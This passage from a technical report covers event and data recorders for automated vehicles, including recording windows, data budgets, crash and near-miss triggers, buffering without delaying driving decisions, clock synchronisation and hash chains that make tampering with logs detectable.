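According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160*, the American carmakers' association AAPC had told the UN body above the working group in April that an EDR is not a research tool. The United States asked to send the proposal back to the working group until its members agreed on the data. The technical case for 10 Hz is strong, because the extra readings take little memory. Industry has a better case on timing, since validating a part that fires airbags takes years.

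The length of the recording needs a separate decision. NHTSA chose 20 seconds after researchers at Virginia Tech found that five-second recordings missed the start of the driver's steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of crashes at intersections and 88% of road departures. Covering the driver's actions in 90% of the cases they studied would take 20 seconds, or 12.3 seconds if intersections were excluded. General Motors considered eight seconds sufficient, and SAE's recorder committee said that the extra time would almost always show a car in steady motion.

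Some signals need a much longer recording. In May 2026, Britain's transport department showed the UN group a crash investigated by the NTSB in which the first alert to the driver lasted 5 seconds and the second 8 seconds, before a third told the driver to take the wheel. A five-second recording could not contain that sequence. For a June meeting, industry proposed keeping drowsiness warnings from the 600 seconds before a collision and distraction warnings from the last 240 seconds, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Warnings are rare and take only a few bytes, so a recorder can keep them far longer than speed readings.

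### A data budget

The following budget is for a hypothetical driverless car that works an eight-hour day. All the inputs are assumptions. Eight cameras, each with 8 million pixels, take 30 images a second at 12 bits a pixel:

8 × 8,000,000 × 30 × 12 ÷ 8 = 2.88 billion bytes a second

The budget allows 64 bytes for each object in the object list, which is enough for a time, an identifier, a label, a position, a speed, a size and a heading.

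| Data | Assumptions | Per second | 14 seconds | Eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw camera images | As above | 2.9 GB | 40 GB | 83 TB |
| Detected objects | 200 objects, 64 bytes each, 10 times a second | 128 kB | 1.8 MB | 3.7 GB |
| Candidate paths | 20 paths of 50 points, 8 bytes a point, plus scores, 10 times a second | 81 kB | 1.1 MB | 2.3 GB |
| Vehicle motion | 20 signals, 4 bytes each, 100 times a second | 8 kB | 0.1 MB | 0.2 GB |

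A one-terabyte drive would hold about 160 days of the processed data in the last three rows, but less than six minutes of raw images. A company can therefore keep the processed outputs continuously but must select which raw data to save. The rejected paths, which the legal lists leave out, would take up only 2.3 GB a day.

Published figures support parts of the budget. Thirty images a second is at the low end of the usual range for vehicle cameras, so the real total could be twice as high. According to *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Chapman, 2022), a TRL report on low-speed automated vehicles, SAE's J3197 standard calls for recording four images a second over the five seconds before a trigger, at one megapixel or the camera's native resolution. At native resolution, the eight assumed cameras would produce 1.9 GB per incident, compared with 14.4 GB for every raw image from the same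 five seconds, a reduction due entirely to the lower frame rate. Images a quarter of a second apart would show roughly when the cyclist came out from behind the van, but the recording would omit most of the images that the software used.

Even large errors in the assumptions would not change the conclusion. One-megapixel cameras would produce 10 TB a day. Compressing the video by an assumed factor of 50 would reduce the original 83 TB to 1.7 TB. However, this would discard detail, so engineers could no longer rerun the software on the exact images it received. Lidar and radar would add to the total.

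The processed data omit anything the perception system failed to detect, which is a serious weakness. If the system missed a cyclist, the object list won't include one, and only the sensor data can show that someone was there.

### Tiered recording

A tiered recorder keeps a short record of every decision and a more detailed one of a few. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes three tiers for automated decisions in general, such as those in fraud detection. The lightest record takes 200 to 500 bytes and contains the time, an identifier, the type of decision, the output and whether a human overrode it. A middle tier of 2 to 5 kB adds the inputs and a summary of the logic when a decision crosses a risk threshold or the system's confidence is low. A full record of 5 to 20 kB, for high-stakes or anomalous decisions, also covers the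 other systems involved and the quality of the data.

Solozobov identifies six trade-offs, three of which matter most in a vehicle. Fuller records take more storage. Saving records in batches is efficient but makes the recorded time of each decision less precise. Writing a record before the system acts adds delay, but writing it afterwards can leave a gap if the recorder falls behind. The other three trade-offs concern methods of proving that nobody has altered a log. Coarser time slots make it more likely that two records share the same digital fingerprint (a short code computed from a record's contents), more independent copies slow the system, and the fastest method needs special hardware.

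Solozobov estimated the logging overhead from other researchers' benchmarks. One method of protecting a log, which links each record to the one before it, handled about 130 records a second. Solozobov estimates that it would handle 25 to 65 light records a second but only 3 to 13 full ones, and describes those figures as conservative. A single process might therefore not keep up with full records for a car making ten decisions a second. Other methods in the comparison are much faster.

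Storage is less of a problem. A car making ten decisions a second makes 288,000 in an eight-hour day. Full records of 20 kB would take 5.8 GB, which the car could easily hold. In a vehicle, tiers are therefore most useful for the sensor data, which Solozobov's records can replace with a digital fingerprint. With the budget above, they could look like this:

| When | What the recorder saves | Size of a 14-second window |
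|---|---|---|
| Always | ADS mode, versions, objects, candidate paths, motion | 3 MB |
| Unusual event | Compressed images from every camera | 0.8 GB |
| Serious event | Raw images, plus lidar, radar and internal software messages | 40 GB or more |

Each of Solozobov's records also states its own tier. This lets an auditor tell a deliberately short record from one that has lost data.

Tiering fails when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong classification. A system that misclassifies a cyclist as a shadow may also assign the situation a low risk, and so save only the light record. In the late stop, the car tracked an "unknown object" for nine cycles, which would be a useful warning sign, but a missed cyclist produces no such sign. A company can partly fill this gap by also saving raw data at random. One 14-second window a day from each of 1,000 cars would give its engineers almost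 four hours of driving to check each day, and would take up about 40 TB of storage a day.

### What each trigger misses

Chapman separates measures of harm that has already happened, such as an airbag firing, from signs of possible harm, such as a close approach. The first kind rarely gives a false alarm but misses many minor incidents. The second catches more incidents but also flags many events that were never dangerous. Chapman recommends using both.

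| Trigger | What it misses | False alarms | In the late stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag deployment | Most collisions with pedestrians and cyclists; minor crashes | Very few | Does not fire |
| Acceleration threshold | Light contact; near misses | Kerbs, debris and potholes; hard braking if the threshold is low | Depends on the threshold |
| Detected contact | Contact away from the sensors; near misses | Debris and harmless bumps | Fires if a sensor covers the front corner |
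| Hard braking | Cases in which the car should have braked and did not | Successful emergency stops | Fires |
| Time to collision | Objects the software did not detect; dangerous driving with nothing in the car's path | Ordinary stops in traffic | Fires if the software predicted that the paths would cross |
| Human report | Anything nobody noticed or reported in time | Mistaken or biased complaints | Fires if the cyclist complains |

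#### Acceleration and contact

Under J3197, recording starts when the car's forward speed changes by more than 0.5 mph within 20 milliseconds. Chapman converts this to 1.13 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object, and warns that this threshold could miss even some fatal incidents. Chapman suggests 0.5 g for automated vehicles that travel at up to 20 mph.

Neither threshold suits the late stop. If the car carried the cyclist along, the car would lose 1.9 km/h, or about 0.36 g if spread evenly over 150 milliseconds. A glancing contact would slow the car less. Hard braking adds about 0.75 g, which brings the total to just under J3197's threshold. The 0.5 g trigger would fire, but braking alone would set it off at every hard stop without a collision. Chapman advises checking any threshold against recordings of the vehicle's normal driving.

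A contact sensor detects touch directly. Some cars have air-filled tubes beneath the body panels, and a pedestrian who presses on a panel compresses the tube. Chapman recommends saving data whenever such a sensor fires, because people often brush against a vehicle with very little force.

The European Commission wants EDRs to detect more collisions of this kind under future UN rules. Its priorities, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Input for EDR Step 3 topics*, include changing the speed-change thresholds, letting the ADS's own collision detection trigger the EDR, and adding a trigger based on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Braking builds up over tenths of a second and an impact over a few thousandths, so jerk can separate a light knock from a hard stop, though it would not separate the knock from a pothole as easily.

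#### Hard braking

A braking trigger can catch an incident before any contact. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026) describes a UN proposal to add automatic emergency braking to the triggers for EDRs. It reports that the group drafting the proposal agreed in March to record from 2.5 seconds before the trigger to 2.5 seconds after. If an ADS recorder used the same window around the brake command in the late stop, the recording would run from 3.4 seconds before impact to 1.6 seconds after, covering the first detection and the collision.

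The car has to brake for this to work. A car that never detected the cyclist would drive on without setting it off.

Sensitive triggers also fill the recorder's memory. OICA and CLEPA object to three of the triggers for lorries and buses: a sudden deceleration, the activation of a safety system, and the vehicle's last stop. These triggers may save data from outside the moments just before or after a crash, and the industry bodies consider sudden deceleration too sensitive for a recorder that must keep its data for several months. They prefer a signal from the restraint system or a new independent trigger, used alongside detected collisions.

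#### Time to collision

FAME's *Time to collision (TTC)* (2025) defines time to collision as the time left before two road users would collide if their speeds stayed the same, taking their paths into account. For a car approaching something straight ahead, this is the distance between them divided by the closing speed. Chapman suggests a threshold of 1.5 to 1.6 seconds for intersections and similar places.

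That threshold would fire during many ordinary stops. Suppose a car brakes gently, at *a* = 2 m/s², and stops *s* = 2 metres behind a stationary queue. Its lowest time to collision on the way is:

√(2*s* ÷ *a*) = √2 ≈ 1.4 seconds

It reaches this value 4 metres from the queue, at 10 km/h. A car that made 200 such stops a day would store 8 TB of raw images, or 0.6 GB if it stored only the processed data. A sensitive trigger is practical if it stores only small records.

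A second condition would remove many of the false alarms. Chapman lists another measure, the deceleration a car needs to avoid a crash, which for a stationary obstacle is the speed squared divided by twice the distance. In the queue, this is only 1 m/s² when the time to collision is lowest. In the late stop, it was about 4 m/s² when the software changed the label to "cyclist". A trigger that fires only when the time to collision is short and the deceleration needed is above 3 m/s² would separate the two cases.

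#### Reports and unusual states

A complaint from a passenger or bystander can reveal an incident that no sensor registered. It usually arrives too late to save the raw data, because a one-terabyte ring buffer would overwrite the images within six minutes. The processed data would still be there months later.

For incidents without contact or a close approach, Chapman recommends triggers such as a sensor fault, an override by a passenger or remote operator, and an exit from the operational design domain. The start of a minimal risk manoeuvre should be a separate trigger, so that an auditor can measure how long the car took to respond after leaving its domain. In the Austin school bus incident, the car's query to its remote assistant could have been a trigger, and the recorder would then have saved images of the bus whether or not the assistant answered correctly.

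### Near misses at the UN

The European Commission proposed a time-to-collision trigger for the DSSAD on 5 November 2025, and versions based on "Euclidean" and predicted time to collision in December. GlobalAutoRegs lists these papers with a position paper from OICA and CLEPA, dated 31 October, and advice from SAE on thresholds. Such a trigger would save data before a collision, and even when the car avoids one, giving regulators evidence of dangerous behaviour without waiting for an injury.

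Industry's complaint about the lorry and bus triggers also applies here. A trigger that fires too often fills storage with events that were not crashes. How serious this problem is in the data budget depends almost entirely on whether the trigger saves images.

In March 2026, the drafting group for EDRs deferred time to collision to a later round of amendments. Industry accepts recording it. OICA and CLEPA's June proposal would have the EDR store time to collision during emergency braking, from 0 to 5 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. An investigator could then see how close the car came to a collision, but only if emergency braking occurred.

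Britain submitted a paper on near misses and "proximity conflict" in January 2025, but the working group postponed the subject. A near miss is hard to define because the same distance can be routine in a car park and alarming on a fast road. Germany already requires records of near-accidents, but Chapman found no clear definition in its law.

Chapman also reports that one early UN proposal counted events above 1.2 g as near-accidents. In a near miss, nothing hits the car, so tyre grip limits how hard it can brake or swerve, to about 1 g for ordinary tyres on dry asphalt. A recorder with that threshold would save data from collisions but from almost no near misses.

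## Recording without delaying the driving decision

The objects, candidate paths and motion data in the budget above come to about 22 kB per decision cycle, and the recorder has to store them without delaying the car's reactions. Recording can run alongside the driving software, so a well-designed recorder adds almost no delay. A safety check that has to approve each decision always adds some delay, and a written explanation that has to be produced before the car acts can add far more.

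### The cost of delay

During a delay, a car keeps following its old instructions. At 120 km/h, it travels 0.33 metres in 10 ms and about 17 metres in half a second. The effect on a crash can be larger than those distances suggest. Suppose a car braking at *a* = 7.5 m/s² would have stopped just short of a stationary lorry. If a delay makes it travel *d* metres further before braking, it hits the lorry at a speed of √(2*ad*).

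| Delay | Distance at 120 km/h | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 0.33 m | 8 km/h |
| 100 ms | 3.3 m | 25 km/h |
| 200 ms | 6.7 m | 36 km/h |
| 500 ms | 17 m | 57 km/h |

Most stops leave some margin, so 10 ms will rarely decide whether a car crashes. Half a second could do so much more often.

Driving software may be slow even without a recorder. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports measurements from a full-size vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The time from sensor data to driving decision averaged 522 ms, of which 369 ms was spent passing messages between programs through ROS 2, an open-source framework for robot software. A recorder that adds traffic to the same channels would increase the largest part of the delay.

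### Why the worst case matters more than the average

A simple program might make a driving decision, write the record to a storage drive and then start the next cycle, with each cycle lasting 100 ms. The decision takes 80 ms and the write usually takes 2 ms, which leaves 18 ms to spare. But one write in a thousand takes 200 ms, perhaps because the drive is reorganising its data or another program is using it.

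The average write still takes only 2.2 ms. But after a slow write, the program finishes 280 ms after the cycle began and misses the next two starts. At 120 km/h, the car travels 10 metres between sets of inputs instead of 3.3 metres. At ten cycles a second, this happens about every 100 seconds, or 288 times in an eight-hour day. A storage drive that took exactly 10 ms for every write would have a much higher average but would never cause a missed cycle.

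Disk access in particular may cause delays. According to the survey *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), Autoware runs almost as fast inside virtual machines and software containers as it does directly on the hardware, except when it reads from or writes to a disk.

Averages hide rare stalls, so engineers also look at percentiles. The 99th percentile is the delay that 99% of cycles stay within. On He and Shi's vehicle, it was 1,037 ms, about twice the average, and the slowest decision took 1,418 ms. At 64 km/h, the car would travel 9 metres during an average decision and 25 metres during the slowest.

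Traffic also affects the delay. *ADPerf* (2025) found that the obstacle detection software in two driving systems tended to take longer when it detected more objects. Crowded streets therefore leave the least time for recording, and they also produce the longest object lists.

### Taking the recorder off the driving path

The simplest remedy is to copy each record into memory instead of writing it straight to the drive. The driving software puts the record in a ring buffer and starts the next cycle, while a second program, the writer, moves the data to storage. If the drive stalls for 200 ms, only the writer has to wait.

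Copying the data takes very little time. *Improvements in data recording path* (Orlov, 2023) describes tests by Apex.AI, a vehicle software company, on a laptop whose memory could move about 27.5 GB a second. At that speed, copying 22 kB would take less than 2 microseconds, counting both the read and the write. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Diagnostic Log and Trace*, a car industry standard, similarly requires that a program hand over its log message and continue, while the logging module sends the message later. The component that writes the record can also hash and sign it to protect against tampering.

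The two programs need a safe way to share the buffer. A common one is a lock, which makes one program wait while the other uses the data. *A first look at ROS 2 applications written in asynchronous Rust* (2025) found that waiting for locks made the running time of a lane-keeping program vary by about 0.2 ms. That variation is tolerable, but if the writer held the lock during a 200 ms write, the driving software would stall as if it had written to the drive itself.

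A design by He and Shi uses no locks. Each sensor has two buffers in shared memory. The sensor's software fills one buffer while other programs read the second, then changes a single number that marks which buffer is current. Those programs always get a complete image, and neither they nor the sensor's software has to wait. On a small Nvidia computer, delivering a camera image this way took 0.25 ms on average, compared with 3.4 ms for the faster of two standard methods.

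In this design, if a new image arrives before a program has read the last one, the new image replaces it. This suits the planner, which needs the latest view, but a recorder that falls behind loses images permanently. The recorder therefore needs its own, longer queue, and each image needs a sequence number so that the recorder can detect any it missed.

Avoiding copies also helps the recorder, because camera images are large. Orlov's tests simulated eight cameras that produced 1.4 GB a second. Removing unnecessary copies cut the recorder's processor load from 74% to 37% and ended the loss of about 8% of the messages. Programs can also avoid copies by running in a single process, but then they lose fault isolation, as *ROS 2 Agnocast* (2025) points out. A bug that crashed the recorder could also crash the planner.

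Apex.AI's recorder uses two threads, which are sequences of instructions that a processor can run side by side. One thread stores incoming messages in a buffer while the other writes a second buffer to the drive, and then they swap buffers. *Minimalistic Autonomous Stack for High-Speed Time-Trial Racing* (2025) describes a similar arrangement on a racing car, where engineers can assign different data sources to different threads.

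A separate thread still competes with the driving software for the processor, so the next step is reserving resources for each. Apex.AI gave the recorder two processor cores and the simulated cameras another four. Setting priorities also helps. When He and Shi gave their message software the highest priority, the longest camera delay fell from 2.4 ms to 0.3 ms. In *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024), a priority scheduler had a shorter worst-case delay than the alternatives on a simulated version of Autoware.

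The recorder should have a lower priority than the driving software, but it needs a guaranteed minimum of processor time, or a busy planner could keep it from running for several seconds. Memory and network bandwidth need similar controls, because dedicated cores do not help if the recorder saturates a link that the cameras also use.

A tap on the vehicle's network separates recording from driving most completely, because it copies passing traffic to a separate computer and sends nothing itself. *ros2probe* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in software. An ordinary ROS 2 recorder has to subscribe to each stream, so the sender transmits a second copy of everything. Yu and colleagues' tool instead reads the packets already arriving at the receiving computer, but it uses some of that computer's processing power, which a hardware tap would not.

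A tap can copy only what crosses the network. If perception and planning exchange data through shared memory to speed up the driving software, the tap misses the software's most useful outputs, the object list and the rejected paths. An engineer who uses both shared memory and a tap therefore has to make the software send those outputs to the recorder as well.

### Sizing the buffer

A buffer between the driving software and the drive has to hold all the data that arrive during the longest stall. Its minimum size is the data rate multiplied by the length of the stall. A stream of 30 MB/s would cover the processed data in the earlier budget plus compressed video from about four of the eight cameras. For a half-second stall:

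30 MB/s × 0.5 s = 15 MB

After the stall, the writer has to clear this backlog while new data keep arriving. A drive that writes 60 MB/s reduces the backlog by 30 MB/s and catches up in half a second. A drive that writes 33 MB/s reduces it by only 3 MB/s and needs five seconds. If a second half-second stall began one second into the slower drive's recovery, the backlog would reach 27 MB and overflow the buffer. Memory is cheap enough to make the buffer large enough for several stalls in a row. Engineers should measure the longest stall on a drive that is hot, worn and nearly full.

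Storage must write at least as fast, on average, as data arrives, because a buffer can only cover temporary stalls. *Building A Multi-Sensor Platform For Autonomous Driving Research* (2026) describes a research vehicle whose cameras produced about 3.1 GB a second, so its builders had to choose storage that could write faster than that. At that rate, covering a half-second stall takes a buffer of about 1.6 GB.

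A crash can cut the power while the latest data are still in memory, and the last half-second may be the most valuable part of the record. Once the stall ends, a 60 MB/s drive takes 0.25 seconds to save 15 MB if no new data arrive. The recorder therefore needs either memory that keeps its contents without power or enough backup power to cover the longest stall plus the save, which is 0.75 seconds in this example.

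A recorder that saves data only after a trigger must also keep data from the seconds before the trigger. At 30 MB/s, seven seconds of data take up 210 MB. *Rosbag2*, the standard recorder in the ROS 2 framework, has a snapshot mode that keeps recent messages in memory and writes them to the drive only on request. This avoids constant writing, but a power cut before the request would erase those messages.

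### When the buffer fills

Any buffer can overflow if the storage drive stalls for long enough. The driving software must then either wait for space or drop data. Waiting keeps the record complete, which might be the right choice for a bank's payment system, but in a car it delays steering and braking and could cause a crash. A driving system should instead drop the data and record that it did so.

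LTTng, a tool that records events inside Linux programs, drops records by default rather than make the program wait. Its manual explains that losing some records is acceptable when the alternative is a substantial delay. Users can choose to make the program wait instead, with a time limit.

The main objection to dropping data is that overflows are most likely on crowded streets, where an auditor may need the record most. Separate buffers largely solve this problem. A 15 MB buffer reserved for objects, paths and motion data would hold 69 seconds of this data at the budgeted rate, however many images the recorder had to drop. LTTng can also give each program its own buffers, so that one busy program cannot fill the others' space.

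Engineers also have to decide whether to lose the newest or the oldest data when a buffer fills up. LTTng supports both. In discard mode, it drops new entries until space becomes available and records exactly how many it dropped. In overwrite mode, which the manual compares to a flight recorder, it clears the oldest block to make room and records how many blocks are missing, but not how many entries they held. Smaller blocks reduce the loss but take more processing. An overflow erases half of a buffer with two 4 MiB blocks, but only an eighth of one with eight 1 MiB blocks, which has four times the overhead.

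Before a trigger, a vehicle's recorder should overwrite the oldest data, because the latest seconds matter most. After a trigger, it should protect the saved window and drop new data if necessary.

A recording system that loses frames without logging the loss can mislead an auditor. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) describes a small vehicle whose recording system was set to save ten frames a second over a wireless link. It saved only 7.5 to 7.9 and gave no warning. The longest gap was 1.04 seconds. A gap that long during the late stop could have hidden everything from the brake command to the impact.

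Even without a long gap, the missing frames would distort the timing. In the late stop, 1.5 seconds passed between the first detection and the brake command. At 7.5 frames a second, the record would contain about 11 frames from that period, and an auditor who assumed a frame every 100 ms would calculate 1.1 seconds. Accurate timestamps prevent this error, but an auditor cannot tell from them whether the recorder lost a frame or the software never produced it.

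AUTOSAR's standard requires a warning when a log buffer overflows, with a count of the messages lost since the previous warning. Rosbag2 can publish similar counts for each data stream. For an audit, the recorder should also save the sequence numbers of the first and last missing messages, so an investigator can tell whether a gap falls within the seconds under investigation.

### Measured overheads

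Tracing, which records when programs send, receive and process messages, can add very little delay. *ros2_tracing* (Bédard, Lütkebohle and Dagenais, 2022) reports an early test on a four-core Intel computer with a real-time version of Linux. Two programs exchanged messages of 1 to 256 KiB, between 100 and 2,000 times a second. Each combination of size and rate ran for an hour with tracing off and an hour with all tracing on. Tracing added an average of 0.0033 ms per message. A decision that depended on 20 messages in sequence would take about 0.07 ms longer, during which a car at 120 km/h travels about 2 millimetres.

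Tracing saves short entries about messages, not their contents, so we can infer little from this result about the overhead of recording camera images. Bédard and colleagues also warn that the overhead could add up on very busy systems. They suggest turning on only about half of the trace points, or tracing only some of the programs.

More recent work on driving software supports both the finding and the warning. *ADPerf* used the built-in logging of two driving systems to time thousands of messages per run, and judged that the logging had a negligible effect on delay. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) cautions that logging the data of an entire driving system uses much of the hardware's capacity and may interfere with real-time operation.

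Yu and colleagues measured where that interference begins. They sent simulated sensor data from one laptop to another over a wired link of 1 gigabit per second, with and without a recorder. The table shows their results beside the earlier ones.

| Measurement | Platform | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bédard and colleagues, event tracing | Four-core Intel computer | 100 to 2,000 messages a second | 0.0033 ms added per message |
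| Orlov, full recording | Laptop with two cores for the recorder | 1.4 GB/s from eight simulated cameras | No messages lost; 37% load on the two cores |
| Yu and colleagues, standard recorder | Two laptops, wired link | One lidar, 435 Mbit/s | Receiving program lost no messages |
| Yu and colleagues, standard recorder | Same | Lidars, cameras and other data, 830 Mbit/s | Receiving program lost 75.5% of its messages |
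| Yu and colleagues, passive capture | Same | Same 830 Mbit/s | Receiving program lost no messages |

The standard recorder doubled the traffic, which did no harm with lidar data alone but overloaded the link at full load. The link could carry roughly 940 Mbit/s. Two copies of the lidar data took 870 Mbit/s, but two copies of the full load needed 1,660 Mbit/s. With a setting that resends lost messages, problems began sooner, and the receiving program lost 19.3% of the lidar messages. An engineer who tested the recorder only on a lightly loaded link would find no problem.

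Orlov's result needs some caution because each test lasted only about 13 seconds, too short to show whether the drive would slow down later. The tests also used the fastest version of the file format, without checksums to detect damaged data.

When Yu and colleagues made the network discard 10% of its packets, the standard recorder and the receiving program each lost about a tenth of the messages, but mostly different ones. The recorder missed only 9% of the messages that the program missed. In the late stop, such a record could contain a lidar sweep that showed the cyclist but never reached the perception software. An auditor would then blame the software for missing the cyclist when the network had lost the data. The passive tool missed exactly the same messages as the receiving program.

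Very detailed tracing can also produce too much data. *Long-term Monitoring of Kernel and Hardware Events to Understand Latency Variance* (2026) reports that tracing every interrupt and every thread switch on a busy data server generated about 104 MB a second, or 9 TB a day. The researchers therefore concluded that they could record only a small subset of events over long periods.

### Testing whether the recorder changes the timing

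Measuring a program can change how it behaves, which engineers call the probe effect. A recorder takes processor time and memory bandwidth, so other threads may run later or finish in a different order. Bédard and colleagues traced a delay in a simulated driving system, where a task that should have run every 100 ms started 107.8 ms after its previous run. Other programs were competing for the processor cores, so the task's thread had waited 9.9 ms for a free one. A recorder's threads can cause the same kind of wait.

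To test whether recording delays driving decisions, engineers can replay the same sensor data on the same vehicle computer with recording on and off, alternating between the two so that temperature changes affect both equally. They need a way to measure delay that works in both conditions, such as a network tap that timestamps incoming sensor data and outgoing brake commands. Bédard and colleagues turned off the processor's power-saving features to get steadier results, but a test for a production car should use the settings customers will have.

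Engineers should then compare the whole distribution of delays. In the earlier example, the slow drive adds 2.2 ms to the average and 2 ms to the median. Because only one write in a thousand is slow, the 99th percentile also rises by about 2 ms. The 200 ms stall appears only in the slowest 0.1% of cycles and in the count of missed cycles.

Detecting rare stalls requires long tests. If a test of *n* cycles contains no stalls, and stalls occur independently of one another, engineers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3/*n* of all cycles would stall. To show with that confidence that stalls affect fewer than one cycle in 100,000, they need 300,000 cycles without a stall, which takes more than eight hours at ten cycles a second. The test should include crowded streets, a nearly full storage drive and deliberate half-second stalls.

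If recording stays on in both testing and normal service, the tests include its effect on timing. Switching on extra logging after an incident is riskier, because it can change the timing enough to hide the fault.

### Checks and explanations before acting

A check that can block a decision has to finish before the car acts, so buffering can't prevent the check from adding delay, though the delay can be small. *Guardauto* (2020) added a runtime protection layer to Autoware. With this layer, messages about the car's position took 0.61 ms to arrive instead of 0.38 ms, and the delay for image messages changed by less than 5%.

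Engineers can also limit how long a check may take. If they allow 5 ms, a car at 120 km/h travels at most about 17 centimetres during the check. If the check runs out of time, the car needs a safe default, such as following the last approved path while slowing down. The delay may be worth accepting because a check, unlike a recorder, can prevent a dangerous action.

Requiring each command's record to be safely on the drive before the command leaves the computer would guarantee a record of every action. But each command would then have to wait for the drive, including during its 200 ms stalls. Requiring only a copy in protected memory would provide nearly the same evidence within microseconds.

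Written explanations take longer than checks because models generate them piece by piece. In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning, took 717 ms per decision on a workstation graphics card. They reduced this to 151 ms, partly by speeding up the reasoning. At 120 km/h, a car would travel 24 metres in 717 ms and 5 metres in 151 ms.

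General-purpose models are slower still. *DrivingBench* (2026) had several of them drive a real Toyota Corolla, which kept moving while they generated each command. The fastest, Astra, took a median of 4.9 seconds to issue a command, and by then the car had typically moved about 4 metres since the last image the model received.

A model has to write its reasoning before acting only if the action depends on that text. *TacitVLA* (2026) describes a model that can write its reasoning while the action is under way. This made it up to 3.4 times faster than a version that wrote first, with the same success rate. However, text that the model writes during an action cannot have influenced that action.

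## Proving that a record is complete and unaltered

After the late stop, the company that runs the car holds most of the evidence about whether its own software was at fault. It chose the recorder, it stores the developer log on its servers, and its engineers know how to read the files. Even an honest company would struggle to prove to a court that nobody had deleted half a second of unfavorable data.

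*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) draws a comparison with aircraft flight recorders, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens, so their value does not depend on trusting the crew. An operator's own log is more like a logbook that the crew writes. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) classes a record as self-report if its author can rewrite it, however detailed it is. US rules require stockbrokers either to use write-once storage or to keep an audit trail from which an examiner can recreate any changed or deleted entry.

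Outsiders can also tamper with logs. *CUSTOS* (2026) describes a 2024 attack on Ivanti Connect Secure, which provides remote access to company networks, in which intruders deleted logs and could evade the product's own integrity checks. Therefore, a check that runs only on the suspect machine is weak evidence.

### Putting every clock on the same time

Even an unaltered record can mislead if the clocks used to timestamp it disagree. *Open-Source LiDAR Time Synchronization System by Mimicking GNSS-clock* (2021) explains that a lidar's internal clock starts when the sensor powers on and has no connection to other sensors or to the time of day. The cameras and the brake controller may also have their own clocks.

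*Boxi* (2025), which describes a set of sensors for robots, gives the resulting position error as speed multiplied by clock error. If the camera and the brake log differ by 50 ms in a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the error is:

20 m/s × 0.05 s = 1 m

The same offset can reverse the order of two events. Suppose the brake log's clock is 50 ms fast:

| Event | True time | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|
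| Brake pressure rises | 10.000 s | 10.050 s |
| Camera shows contact with the cyclist | 10.030 s | 10.030 s |

A 50 ms timing offset can make a record show a car braking 20 ms after it hit a cyclist, when it actually started braking 30 ms before. If the car is turning at 30 degrees a second, the same offset also rotates the recorded scene by 1.5 degrees, which moves an object 25 metres away by about 65 cm.

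Setting the clocks only at the start of a trip is not enough, because they run at slightly different speeds. A cheap clock could plausibly gain 20 microseconds every second, which would make it 50 milliseconds fast after about 42 minutes.

*OmniHD-Scenes* (2024) describes a research car that kept its sensors synchronised throughout a drive. One computer, the master clock, took the time from satellites and sent electrical pulses that triggered all six cameras together. The lidar and the computer that handled the radars synchronised to the master clock over the network, using the Precision Time Protocol (PTP).

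Under the Precision Time Protocol (PTP), the master and follower clocks are used to time a message in each direction. For example, the message to the follower might appear to take 3 ms and the reply 1 ms. If the true delay is the same both ways, it is 2 ms, and the follower's clock is 1 ms fast. Sensors should also timestamp data at the moment of measurement, because network links, USB controllers and the operating system all add variable delays.

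*PixSet* (2021) reports typical timing errors of 6 µs for the cameras and 350 µs for the lidar on another research car. At 20 m/s, the car travels 7 mm in 350 µs. However, a lidar measures points throughout each sweep. At ten sweeps a second, the first and last points may be almost 100 ms apart, so each point needs its own timestamp.

Synchronisation can also fail during a drive, and *Self-Assessment and Correction of Sensor Synchronization* (2024) presents a method for detecting this. Sensors fixed to the same car must turn together, so if one appears to start turning 50 ms after another, its timestamps are probably late. The software then corrects the timestamps or discards the data. The recorder should save both the original timestamp and the correction, because an auditor may need to know which time the driving software used.

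### Tying the record to one exact system

The recorder that UN Regulation 157 requires stores a software version code. According to UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), published by the UN body that hosts the vehicle standards forum, the manufacturer defines this code, which represents the software relevant to the vehicle's approval. Two slightly different builds could therefore share a code. A digital fingerprint of the installed files is more precise, because it changes if anyone alters a single bit. To identify the system behind a decision, a record needs:

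- the identity of the vehicle and of the recorder
- fingerprints of the software on each computer, and of the trained numbers in each neural network
- the settings, including the calibration of each sensor
- the map version, with a fingerprint of the part in use
- every message to and from remote staff, with its content, its sender and the times of sending and receipt

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar list for AI agents that carry out tasks on computers. When a person approves an action, the recorder saves who approved it, when, and the question the person saw. The paper recommends a digital signature that ties the approval to that particular action. In the Austin school bus incident, such a record would show which question the assistant was answering when they replied "No", and the signature would prevent anyone from later attaching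 the reply to a different question.

### Chaining the records together

A hash function computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, from data. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash from data of any length. It is designed so that any change to the data gives a completely different hash, and so that nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

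hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, || means joining the two end to end, and H is the hash function. The chain starts from an agreed value h₀, such as a hash of the car's identity and the trip number.

Suppose the impact in the late stop happened at 18:42:07.5. The table shows three records from that stop, with short invented codes in place of real hashes. In the last column, someone has changed the time in the second record to 18:42:06.5, so that the car appears to have braked one decision cycle after recognising the cyclist instead of six.

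| Record | Original content | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 18:42:05.1, unknown object | 7a3f | 7a3f |
| r₂ | 18:42:06.0, cyclist | c91e | 48d2 |
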